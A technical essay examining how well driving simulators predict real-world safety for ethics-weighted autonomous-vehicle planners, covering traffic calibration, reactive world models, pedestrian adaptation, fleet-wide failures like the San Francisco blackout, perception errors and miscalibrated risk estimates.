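Another way to test simulated traffic is to let it run and count the crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and reports 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of real Michigan data. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports a similarly close match at a single roundabout, with 1.25 simulated and 1.21 real crashes per 10,000 kilometres.

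The Mcity agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation was tuned to match the real crash data. An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes simulated drivers who mostly follow rules like those of the Intelligent Driver Model. At each time step, each driver has some probability of overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. The researchers adjusted these probabilities until the rate, types and locations of the crashes matched the Michigan data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) says the adjustment assumes that crashes from a given error are proportional to how often drivers make that error. The match shows that the adjustment worked, as expected. Liu, Wang and colleagues also simulated traffic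 density, speeds and waiting times, but they had no real data to compare these with.

Calibrating human error is still much better than leaving it out, but different errors can produce the same crash rate. In the braking example, the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², and a follower that takes more than 1.25 seconds to react hits it. If the ego vehicle noticed the cyclist sooner and braked at 2 m/s², the follower would have about 2.4 seconds. Two simulated populations could both have nearly everybody reacting within a second, with the slowest 2% of drivers taking 1.5 seconds in one and 3 seconds in the other. Those slow drivers would hit the ego vehicle in both populations when it brakes at 4 m/s², but braking at 2 m/s² would prevent the crashes only for the drivers who take 1.5 seconds.

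| | 2% react after 1.5 seconds | 2% react after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate with abrupt braking | 2% | 2% |
| Crash rate with gentle braking | 0% | 2% |

Two populations of simulated road users can both exactly match the crash rate of recorded traffic in which cars braked abruptly, even though gentle braking would eliminate the crashes in one population and make no difference in the other. A simulator can therefore reproduce human crash statistics and still be wrong about whether a planner that brakes more gently would reduce crashes.

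A more demanding test is whether a model can predict crash rates it wasn't fitted to. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the morning peak hour at five junctions in Leeds, five times each, with a rule-based model and a learned one. The learned model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, and the researchers didn't adjust it to the junctions' crash records.

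They estimated crashes from conflicts, using extreme value theory. For each conflict, take the shortest time to collision and put a minus sign in front of it, so that larger numbers are more dangerous and zero is a crash. Then fit a curve to all the values above a threshold $u$ and extend it to zero:

$$R = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{0 - u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

$R$ is the share of these conflicts that should end in a crash, and the scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ come from the fit. With a threshold of 2 seconds ($u = -2$), $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\xi = -0.1$, the bracket is 0.5 and $R = 0.5^{10}$, or about one crash per 1,000 conflicts. The result is sensitive to the shape, since changing $\xi$ to $-0.15$ lowers $R$ to about one in 10,000.

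Crash predictions based on conflicts in the learned model were consistent with the police data. The rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, probably because it used the software's default settings, which were not fitted to these junctions. The learned model's simulated crashes were a poor predictor of the real crash rate, which makes sense because its training data contained many near misses and almost no crashes.

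The Leeds result is a reason to trust simulated conflicts somewhat more than simulated crashes when judging a planner, at least with learned traffic. But it covers only crashes between vehicles at five junctions, and all the drivers were human, so it can't show how people would react to an automated vehicle.

### World models that react

A world model is a learned simulator that generates both the car's camera views and the movement of traffic. In many world models, the ego vehicle moves freely while other road users follow fixed paths, so these models improve on log replay only in image quality. Newer ones let other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle.

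Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, tested four reactive models on 288 unusual scenes, comparing 1,715 simulated vehicles with the same vehicles in the recordings. In World Engine, the strongest earlier model, vehicles began to react at about the right moment but twice as hard, with a median peak acceleration or braking of 4.7 m/s², against 2.3 m/s² in the recordings. In another model, RealEngine, vehicles were slowing down in 73% of their reactions, against 46% in the recordings, and covered 27% less distance.

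If simulated traffic brakes for the ego vehicle more readily than real traffic does, any planner will look safer than it is. The effect is largest for an assertive planner, because other road users get out of its way.

Hu and colleagues' own model had a mismatch with the recordings 85% smaller than World Engine's. Its simulated drivers were trained first by imitation and then in the full simulation, with a reward for matching the recorded distribution of reactions. The second stage cut the mismatch left after imitation by a little over 40%. It also lowered the share of reactions in which the drivers braked from 66% to 50%. This stage used one particular driving system, so the drivers' behaviour may be less accurate around a different one.

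The simulators still produce too many collisions, so an absolute crash rate from any of them would be far too high. Simulated vehicles collided in 9.7% of cases in Hu and colleagues' model and in 10.4% to 23.1% in the other three. The rate in the recordings is 3.5%, counting overlaps between the boxes drawn around vehicles as collisions.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and rare behaviour

Evidence is thinnest for pedestrians and cyclists, the people ethics-weighted planners are most meant to protect. The Leeds crash data and Hu and colleagues' comparison cover only vehicles. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the time-to-collision part of the 2025 Sim Agents Challenge score also applies only to vehicles. A model could simulate cyclists who never wobble and pedestrians who never hesitate, and its score would drop only a little.

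The way simulated pedestrians behave can greatly change a test's results. In another test, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, through simulated encounters with people crossing the road. It hit someone in none of the 50 cases at a crosswalk and in 26 of the 33 cases away from one. If every simulated pedestrian had used the crosswalk, the test would have found no collisions.

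Simulated drivers can also lack rare behaviour without any obvious sign. Peng and colleagues found that SimEngine, a simulator they compared with their crash generator, produced mostly near-crashes and relatively few collisions. Its output might look dangerous enough to a tester, but the worst outcomes would be too rare.

### When people learn how the car behaves

Everything so far concerns recorded behaviour. Once automated vehicles are common, people will learn how these cars behave and may act differently around them. Recordings made before then cannot contain that change, so even a very good model trained on them may not reproduce it.

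Adam Millard-Ball made the best-known version of this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps out gains time if the car yields and risks serious injury if it doesn't. With human drivers, who may be distracted, drunk or stubborn, the pedestrian usually waits. If the car is certain to yield, pedestrians can cross wherever they like without fear of being hit. Millard-Ball thinks this could make city centres better for people on foot, but it would also make automated vehicles slow and unattractive there.

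The logic fits in one line. Let $q$ be the chance that the car fails to yield, $b$ the benefit of not having to wait, and $L$ the loss from being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q < \frac{b}{b+L}.$$

If being hit is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian will cross only if they think the chance that a vehicle won't stop is below about 0.1%. They will therefore wait if they think 1% of drivers won't stop, but cross if they think 0.01% of automated vehicles won't.

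Differences between simulated and real behavior can more easily change the size of a safety gain than reverse it. Suppose one planner is a tenth as likely as another to hit a person who steps out. A simulator in which the same number of people step out for both planners would show 90% fewer collisions. If people on real streets step out five times as often in front of the safer planner, the reduction is 50%. These collisions would increase only if people stepped out more than ten times as often. But each extra person in the road also makes the car brake, which risks a rear-end collision.

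People can exploit driverless cars. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In 2024, two men there stood in front of a Waymo car to demand a passenger's phone number, and the car stayed where it was until they left. Few people would try that with a human driver. But these incidents made the news, so they can't show how often ordinary pedestrians take advantage of the cars.

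But in an early field experiment, people didn't rush to exploit a car that appeared to be driverless. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The interactions went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as somebody was about to cross. They were meeting such a car for the first time, though, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about people who have had time to learn that it always stops.

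The argument convinces me as an account of incentives, but much less as a forecast. Before acting on the incentive, pedestrians have to recognise the car, trust that it has seen them and trust the human driver in the next lane. Developers can also make the car slightly less accommodating, which changes both the incentive and the planner that was tested in the simulator.

Drivers also adapt to automated cars. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Human Drivers Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people share a real road with a car they believed was automated. The drivers accepted smaller gaps when pulling out in front of it than with an ordinary car, and they left less room after overtaking it. They drove even closer when given favourable information about the car's behaviour. Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) analysed recordings from Waymo's test cars and found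 that people followed them with shorter time gaps and steadier speeds than they followed human drivers.

Following more closely uses up some of the safety margin. In the braking example, a gap of 7.5 metres instead of 10 would cut the time to react from 1.25 seconds to 1 second, and the attentive driver in the table would only just avoid a crash.

Boggs, Wali and Khattak (2020) studied 113 crashes involving automated test vehicles in California and found that about 61% were rear-end collisions. That share can't show whether unexpected braking is to blame, because a car that avoids most other kinds of crash will have a high share of rear-end collisions even if drivers rear-end it no more often than they rear-end other cars.

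Some planners allow for reactions within a single encounter. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) explains that a planner which treats other people's movements as fixed can freeze, because it finds no safe gap and doesn't account for the possibility that somebody might make one. The paper's planner moves in ways that help reveal how the other driver responds. It uses CVaR to set its safety margin, and widens the margin while that response is uncertain. In 5,000 simulations of merging and of junctions without signals, it succeeded 94.6% and 93.2% of the time and collided 1.2% and 1.4% of the time, better than the planners it was compared with. The analysis assumes that the other driver's character doesn't change during the encounter, but over months, a driver who has learned that the car edges forward to test people could stop giving way.

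### Many cars, one mistake

Simulator tests usually put one ego vehicle among simulated people. On a real street, another car nearby may be running the same software, and if one mishandles a situation, the other probably will too.

Failures with a shared cause can change the tail without changing the average. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and, on average, one stalls each day. If the stalls are independent, an average of 4.4 cars stall on the worst 1% of days. If every stall comes from a shared fault that stops the whole fleet once every 1,000 days, that average is 100. Testing one car can't distinguish these fleets, because each car stalls equally often in both.

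San Francisco had a day of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped well at first and that problems grew as the outage continued into the evening.

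SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes the figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which is probably more accurate, since the same car could stop several times. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

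Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. If each operator answers one request a minute, the 70 of them can keep up with 70 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait about 13 minutes.

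Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one dark traffic light, and Waymo says it introduced the practice out of caution when its fleet was smaller. But when a whole fleet did this in a blackout, it blocked streets and held up emergency crews. An ethics-weighted planner would have missed this harm, because its risk formula covers only the road users around the car in the next few seconds, not a patient in a delayed ambulance.

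Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. After the outage, Waymo began sending its fleet information about regional power failures so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. But an update can spread a new fault just as fast, as the school bus recall showed. KQED reports that San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood has since asked for an explanation of another Waymo traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026.

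### When each car waits for the other

Two cautious cars can also block each other. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a video of two Waymo cars stopped at a junction, with traffic building up behind one until the other turned right. According to Carscoops, three Waymo cars got stuck at a dead end in San Francisco in December 2025. Two of them had touched, and an employee had to come and clear the scene.

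Suppose two waiting cars each start to move in any given second with probability $p$, independently of each other. The chance that at least one starts in that second is $1-(1-p)^2$, and the chance that both do is $p^2$.

| Chance of moving, each second | Average wait | Both move at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 seconds | 5% of standoffs |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 0.5% of standoffs |
| 0% | Forever | Never |

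More caution leads to fewer conflicts but longer blockages. Two identical planners with no randomness, in exactly symmetrical positions, would always make the same move at the same time. People usually settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

When two driverless cars block each other, they may be easier to separate if they come from different companies, because one is likely to be bolder. But each company's software may not predict the other's cars well. On a narrow street in Austin in October 2026, a Waymo met a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox coming the other way, while a Tesla Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. According to World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, the Zoox reversed until a parked vehicle blocked it, and the Waymo kept advancing although it seemed to have room to pass. The video ends before any of the cars gets out. Commenters guessed that the Waymo had mistaken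 the front of the Zoox for its back and was trying to follow it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that about a week later, a Waymo in the same city turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab trapped between two Waymos.

Tesla has also published clips of its own cars braking for other companies' robotaxis. In one, described in Infobae's *En video* (2026), a Waymo car swings wide on a right turn and partly enters the Tesla's lane. The clips show that such encounters happen and can end well, but because Tesla chose them, they don't show how often either occurs.

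All of these cases happened at low speed, and none of the reports mentions an injury. They matter mainly because such encounters are becoming more common. Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). If automated vehicles make up a share $f$ of traffic and mix evenly with other vehicles, about $f^2$ of encounters between two vehicles involve no human driver. A rise from 1% of traffic to 10% would therefore make these encounters 100 times as common.

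A developer can already fill a simulated district with copies of its own planner, cut the power to the traffic lights and make all the cars share one queue for remote help. Testing with a competitor's planner is harder, because companies don't normally share them. A model trained on recordings of the competitor's cars could replace it, but the model would be out of date as soon as the competitor changed its software.

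## Checking whether risk estimates and ethical weights carry over

A planner may do worse on the street than in the simulator because it has poorer information there, even if the scenario bank matches the city's traffic and the simulated people behave like real ones. Errors in a real car's estimates of where people are affect every calculation of risk and fairness.

### What the simulator supplies

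| Information | In EthicAR's simulator | On a street |
|---|---|---|
| Current positions and speeds | Accurate for everyone | Estimates, with some people missing and some phantom objects |
| Future paths of pedestrians and cyclists | Their true paths, with random noise added | Forecasts |
| Future paths of vehicles | Forecasts from a neural network | Forecasts from less accurate starting positions |

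EthicAR uses forecasts only in training and scoring, so a bad forecast on the street can't directly affect its driving, but failing to detect a cyclist can. Geisslinger's planner calculates risks while it drives, so both forecasting and detection errors affect it. Li and Okhrin list forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists as future work that would make their system more ready for real roads.

### Missed people and phantom objects

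Most perception errors do no harm. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) graded errors on two public driving datasets, partly by how hard a car would have to brake or steer to avoid an object it had missed. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they set for calling an error critical. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes separate scores for pedestrians in immediate danger, since missing somebody in a distant crowd matters much less.

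Which errors are critical also depends on the planner. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at each location around the car and check whether the planner would then act differently. They use the results to decide which parts of a camera image to process at high resolution. Their method used about a quarter of the pixels and led to the same action as full high-resolution processing in about 98% of frames.

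The same probe could show how perception errors affect a comparison between planners. A planner that overtakes a cyclist depends on detecting oncoming traffic, while one that stays behind mostly doesn't. If the detector sometimes misses oncoming motorcycles, a simulator with perfect perception understates the advantage of staying behind. Phantom objects can have the opposite effect, because a cautious planner may brake for more of them and risk more rear-end collisions.

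How long a perception error lasts also affects the risk of a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the car's perception. When it was missing for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The experiment concerned deliberate attacks on laser scanners, so it isn't evidence of how often sensors fail this way in ordinary driving.

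Independent random errors would rarely cause such a long gap. A detector might miss a cyclist in 5% of frames, at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of five given frames is about one in 3 million. If the same misses come in half-second blocks, perhaps because parked vans hide the cyclist, the detector misses the cyclist for one half-second in 20. Real errors can persist like this. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test in which a detector recognised a stop sign with high confidence, but that confidence dropped while a person partly blocked the sign.

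Tests that assume reliable perception can hide a large difference between two driving systems. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) tested the system of that name and an earlier one, CoDriving, in 72 simulated scenarios. Both systems use roadside sensors as well as the car's own. With the car's own sensors working normally, CoSel collided in 17 scenarios and CoDriving in 19. When the researchers removed pedestrians from what the car's own sensors detected, CoSel collided in 19 and CoDriving in 32.

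### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

If a two-dimensional normal forecast is correct, a share $1 - e^{-D^2/2}$ of outcomes lies within $D$ standard deviations of the most likely position. This share is 39% for $D = 1$, 86% for $D = 2$ and 99% for $D = 3$.

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, compared these shares with where pedestrians went in four sets of recordings. The results below are averages for Social-LSTM, an established pedestrian predictor. The last column, calculated from the two shares, is the number by which the stated spread must be multiplied to give the observed share.

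| Within | Expected | Observed | Correction to the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D = 1$ | 39% | 54% | × 0.8 |
| $D = 2$ | 86% | 78% | × 1.1 |
| $D = 3$ | 99% | 89% | × 1.4 |

The predictor overstated the uncertainty in ordinary movements and understated it in unusual ones. People ended up more than three standard deviations from their predicted positions about ten times as often as the forecast implied. The correction needed ranges from 0.8 to 1.4, so no single factor can fix the whole forecast, and one that looks right on average would leave the tail too thin.

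Calibration gets worse in unfamiliar places. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found that the average calibration error of DSTIGCN, a newer predictor, rose from 0.109 to 0.196 when the test location was not in the training data.

EthicAR's collision score, which is $e^{-D^2/2}$ where the outlines overlap, is very sensitive to errors in the stated spread. If the true spread is 1.5 times the stated one, a stated $D$ of 2 is really 1.33, and the score should be 0.41 instead of 0.135.

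| Stated $D$ | Score | Score with 1.5 times the spread | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.41 | 3 times |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 12 times |

Using the wrong spread changes low scores by the largest factor, so it can change which trajectory looks safer. Suppose one trajectory has $D = 1$ and a harm of 0.1, another has $D = 2$ and a harm of 0.4, and the outlines overlap in both. With the wrong spread, their risks are 0.061 and 0.054, so the second looks slightly safer. With the correct spread, the risks are 0.080 and 0.164, so the second is about twice as dangerous.

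Li and Okhrin added the noise that produced the spread for pedestrians and cyclists in their tests. Their scores therefore provide no evidence about a real forecaster's errors for these road users, who are the most exposed to harm.

### When an estimated risk of zero is wrong

In the simulator, a zero from EthicAR's formula is strong evidence that the car won't hit a cyclist, because the formula uses the cyclist's true path. With a real forecast, a zero means only that the car won't hit the cyclist if the forecast is right.

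For example, suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare. If the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, there is about a 16% chance that the cyclist will move far enough towards the car to close the gap, but the formula still gives a risk of zero.

CoSel considers several possible futures for each road user, but it also produces false zeros. Li and colleagues checked its estimates in two simulated towns, using test trajectories that continued at constant speed for four seconds. When the system had only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories with an estimated risk of zero hit somebody. Adding detections from roadside sensors and other vehicles reduced this to 2.8%. Replacing the forecasts with everyone's true future still left 1.8%, probably because the sensors had missed some road users or misplaced them. These results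 suggest that better forecasts alone wouldn't eliminate false zeros, but the percentages aren't crash rates, since no planner chose the test trajectories.

In the middle of the scale, CoSel instead overestimated risk. When it estimated a collision risk of 0.35, the observed frequency was 0.24, and when it estimated 0.65, the observed frequency was 0.46. Multiplying every estimate by about 0.7 would nearly correct these, but the false zeros would stay at zero. A planner's estimates can therefore be too cautious on average and still miss some of the collisions that make up the tail.

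EthicAR's training also penalises every actual collision, whatever the formula estimated, so the policy can learn to avoid some crashes that the formula wrongly scores as zero. But a near miss with a score of zero adds nothing to the ethical cost, and a rare type of crash may not occur often enough in training for the policy to learn from it.

A risk estimate can also be falsely zero if it considers only a driver's most likely path. Suppose an oncoming driver has a 90% chance of going straight, which is safe, and a 10% chance of turning across the ego vehicle's path, which would cause a collision 80% of the time. A formula that checks only the most likely path gives zero, while the average over both intentions is 0.08. According to *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), even such an average can underestimate the risk when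 an unlikely intention is very dangerous. In this example, 0.08 is correct if 10% of drivers turn, but if 30% turn there, the risk is 0.24.

### Why exaggerating uncertainty can backfire

Widening every spread because forecasts seem too confident can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on the planner. It raises the score in EthicAR's formula wherever the outlines overlap. But Geisslinger's planner adds up the probability inside the car's outline, so a wider spread can lower its estimate by moving probability out of that outline.

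Suppose the car is heading straight for a pedestrian's most likely position and will hit the pedestrian if they are within 1 metre of that position. The probability of a collision is then $1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the pedestrian's possible positions in metres.

| Spread | Collision probability | EthicAR's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1 m | 0.39 | 1 |
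| 2 m | 0.12 | 1 |

If the true spread is 0.5 metres, an engineer who enters 2 metres to be cautious reduces the estimated risk by 86%. Researchers call this probability dilution.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, produced this effect with a small simulated robot moving through a crowd. They made the stated uncertainty too small or too large, both for the pedestrians' future positions and for the robot's own position. These are the results in their densest crowd:

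| Pedestrians' uncertainty | Robot's own uncertainty | Predicted risk | Time in collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.6% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

Exaggerating the pedestrians' uncertainty made the robot slower and more successful. Exaggerating the robot's own uncertainty as well halved the predicted risk, and the robot sped up and failed much more often. All three versions predicted far less risk than occurred. A real car with sensible settings would probably have smaller errors, since the researchers deliberately chose the settings tested here.

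### Equal weights don't stay equal

Errors in probability also change what the ethical weights mean, because the Bayes term depends on probability and the maximin term doesn't. Take two trajectories that are equal in every other respect, with equal weights and a maximin exponent of 1:

| | Average risk | Greatest harm | Sum | Sum with half the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
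| Trajectory B | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.330 |

The planner chooses B with the original probabilities and A with half of them. No one has changed an ethical principle or a weight, but halving the probabilities has the same effect on this choice as doubling the weight on maximin. If $s$ is the factor that corrects the probabilities, the planner prefers B when

$$0.02s + 0.32 < 0.05s + 0.30, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

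Weights that people agreed on after seeing simulator results could therefore produce different trade-offs on the street. The balance between risk and travel time also changes, because the mobility cost doesn't depend on collision probabilities.

The balance between the Bayes and equality terms stays the same if every probability is wrong by the same factor, but not if the errors differ between groups. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.04 each for a passenger, another driver and a pedestrian, but the pedestrian's true risk is 0.08. The planner calculates an equality cost of zero when the true cost is 0.027, so the equality term doesn't steer the car away from the pedestrian.

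This also complicates the comparison between EthicAR's ethical and selfish modes. The selfish cost is only the risk to the ego vehicle, so halving all the probabilities halves it. The ethical cost falls by less because it includes the maximin term. The same cost limit would therefore loosen more for the selfish mode if the probabilities were corrected downwards, and tighten more if they were corrected upwards. Part of the measured difference between the modes may come from this uneven effect on the limit.

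### The ceiling needs correct absolute probabilities

Multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest average risk, but it can change which trajectories are below a fixed ceiling. Suppose the maximum acceptable risk is 0.05, and the true risks are 0.08 for overtaking a cyclist and 0.03 for waiting. If the planner's estimates are half the true values, overtaking has an estimated risk of 0.04 and becomes acceptable. If the estimates are double the true values, both options exceed the ceiling. The planner then minimises risk without regard to progress, and may stop in traffic unnecessarily.

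Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling improves decisions only if the car's risk assessment is reliable. Li and colleagues' results show how a similar threshold behaves in practice. They replayed simulated drives with several limits on predicted risk, to see when CoSel would have flagged the planner's choice as too risky:

| Limit | Collision scenarios flagged in time | Median warning | False alarms in harmless scenarios |
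|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 of 11 | 5.9 s | 11.4% of time steps |
| 0.3 | 9 of 11 | 2.3 s | 5.4% of time steps |
| 0.5 | 8 of 11 | 1.9 s | 3.3% of time steps |

The chosen limit of 0.3 corresponded to an observed risk of about 0.2 in the validation towns. In a city where an estimate of 0.3 corresponded to an observed risk of 0.4, keeping the same limit would allow twice as much risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues suggest setting the ceiling to match human driving as a starting point, but this requires a further conversion, because human risk is usually a rate per kilometre and the ceiling applies to a single two-second trajectory. If a car followed a trajectory with a true risk of 0.05 once every 1,000 kilometres, it would seriously injure somebody about every 20,000 kilometres, far more often than human drivers do. A ceiling of 0.05 could still be safe if the car almost never came near it,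 but how often it would depends on the local traffic.

### Harm and responsibility in another country

Geisslinger's American harm curve may not suit other countries, because the same change in speed may cause different injuries where people's ages and vehicle shapes differ. A city can fit the whole curve to its own population without treating an older pedestrian differently from a younger one.

The formula gives almost the same harm estimate for a pedestrian hit by a small hatchback as for one hit by a large pickup truck at the same speed. With EthicAR's coefficients for a side impact, raising the vehicle's mass from 1,500 to 2,500 kg increases the estimated harm to an 80 kg pedestrian hit at 10 m/s only from 0.074 to 0.076. The formula also does not include the height or shape of the vehicle's front.

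A local correction wouldn't change all harms by the same factor. If the odds of serious injury in a city are twice those given by the curve, a harm of 0.08 becomes 0.15, but a harm of 0.75 becomes only 0.86. Doubling the odds has the same effect as adding 3.9 m/s to the change in speed. The correction nearly doubles the risk of a mild collision but raises the risk of a severe one by about 14%, which can change the planner's choice between them.

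The responsibility term depends on local law as well as physics. In Idaho, a cyclist may treat a stop sign as a yield sign and roll through after checking for traffic, which is illegal in many other states. If breaking the rule gives the cyclist a responsibility share of 0.5, the same risk of 0.10 to the cyclist counts in full in Idaho but as only 0.05 in the combined Bayes and responsibility terms in those states.

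Perception errors can make this worse. If the car misclassifies a cyclist's green light as red, it may wrongly assign responsibility to the cyclist and give less weight to their safety. Neither Geisslinger's team nor Li and Okhrin included responsibility in their tests, so the simulator results can't show how a responsibility term would work in any city. Omitting the term on real streets would match the tests, but the planner would then weigh a reckless driver's risk the same as anyone else's.

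### Recalibration, local data and sensitivity analysis

Testers can use local recordings to check whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty is right. They don't need crashes for this, because they can compare every forecast with the person's real position a few seconds later. Checking collision probabilities directly is much harder. To estimate a collision risk of one in 1,000 to within about 30%, testers would need to observe roughly 43 collisions, which would take about 43,000 encounters at that level of risk.

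Recalibration on local data can work well. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) used half of the test data from each of five unfamiliar scenes to adjust the forecast regions. On the other half, the regions contained the true outcome 90.9% of the time on average, against a target of 90%.

But a good average can hide a bad result for a dangerous manoeuvre. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a simple forecast that assumes constant speed and direction. Regions designed to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 66.9% for turning road users. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the forecast errors. The mix of manoeuvres mattered more than the city for this forecaster, so testers should calibrate turns and crossings separately.

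*When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that recalibration also stops being valid when conditions change. The correction Chang and Ahmed use would need a new calibration after any software update that changed the forecasts or the choice of trajectory.

Better calibration can make driving safer but slower. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained the predictor DSTIGCN to estimate its uncertainty more accurately, a simulated robot's collision rate fell from 20% to 9% across 44 scenarios from one dataset. The forecasts' average position error nearly tripled, and the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal. The robot had only about five fewer collisions, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Some other predictors didn't improve.

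EthicAR's collision formula also needs fixing, because it would produce false zeros even with a perfect forecast. A direct method is to draw thousands of possible positions for each road user and count how often the outlines overlap. Kern and Birkner (2026) note in *MoCCA* that this is often too slow for real-time driving, while faster methods that simplify vehicles' shapes can underestimate the collision probability. But testers could use the slower method to check the published rankings, because speed doesn't matter when rescoring finished simulator runs.

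A city can refit the harm curve to its own crash and hospital records. A small city will have too few serious injuries for a precise fit and may need to pool its data with similar cities. Police records also miss many minor collisions, which makes the average collision look more harmful than it is.

When good local data aren't available, sensitivity analysis can show how much an error would matter. In the comparison of trajectories A and B, the choice changes if the true probabilities are less than 67% of the estimates. With the average weights from Geisslinger's survey, it changes only below 43%. If local evidence puts the ratio of true to estimated probabilities between 0.8 and 1.2, the choice stays the same with either set of weights. If the ratio could be as low as 0.5, the choice stays the same only with the survey weights.

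Rescoring old runs is not enough, because the planner would have driven differently with different estimates. Testers can rerun Geisslinger's planner with new values, but they would have to retrain EthicAR for each new set of values. They should also vary several inputs together, since an overconfident forecast and an underestimated harm can reinforce each other.

If the car never detects a pedestrian, it has no risk estimate for that person to adjust. In CoSel's tests with pedestrians removed from the car's own sensors, the predicted risk stayed at zero throughout the three seconds before impact in 5 of 19 collisions. Testers can look for such failures by hiding pedestrians from the planner for realistic lengths of time while keeping them in the simulated street. Running both planners with the same gaps in perception would show whether the safer one remains safer.

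## Comparing simulation and reality in matched tests

Checking each part of a simulator separately can't show whether the errors add up or cancel out. A matched test compares whole runs instead. Testers run a scenario in the simulator, run the same scenario with a physical car, and compare the two results. If every run either passes or fails, there are four possibilities:

| | Passes physically | Fails physically |
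|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | Agreement | Missed failure |
| Fails in simulation | False alarm | Agreement |

Missed failures are usually worse, because nobody investigates a test that passed. False alarms waste engineers' time and can lead a city to reject a good planner.

The overall rate of agreement can hide both. If 2 of 100 scenarios fail in physical tests and all 100 pass in the simulator, agreement is 98% even though the simulator missed every failure.

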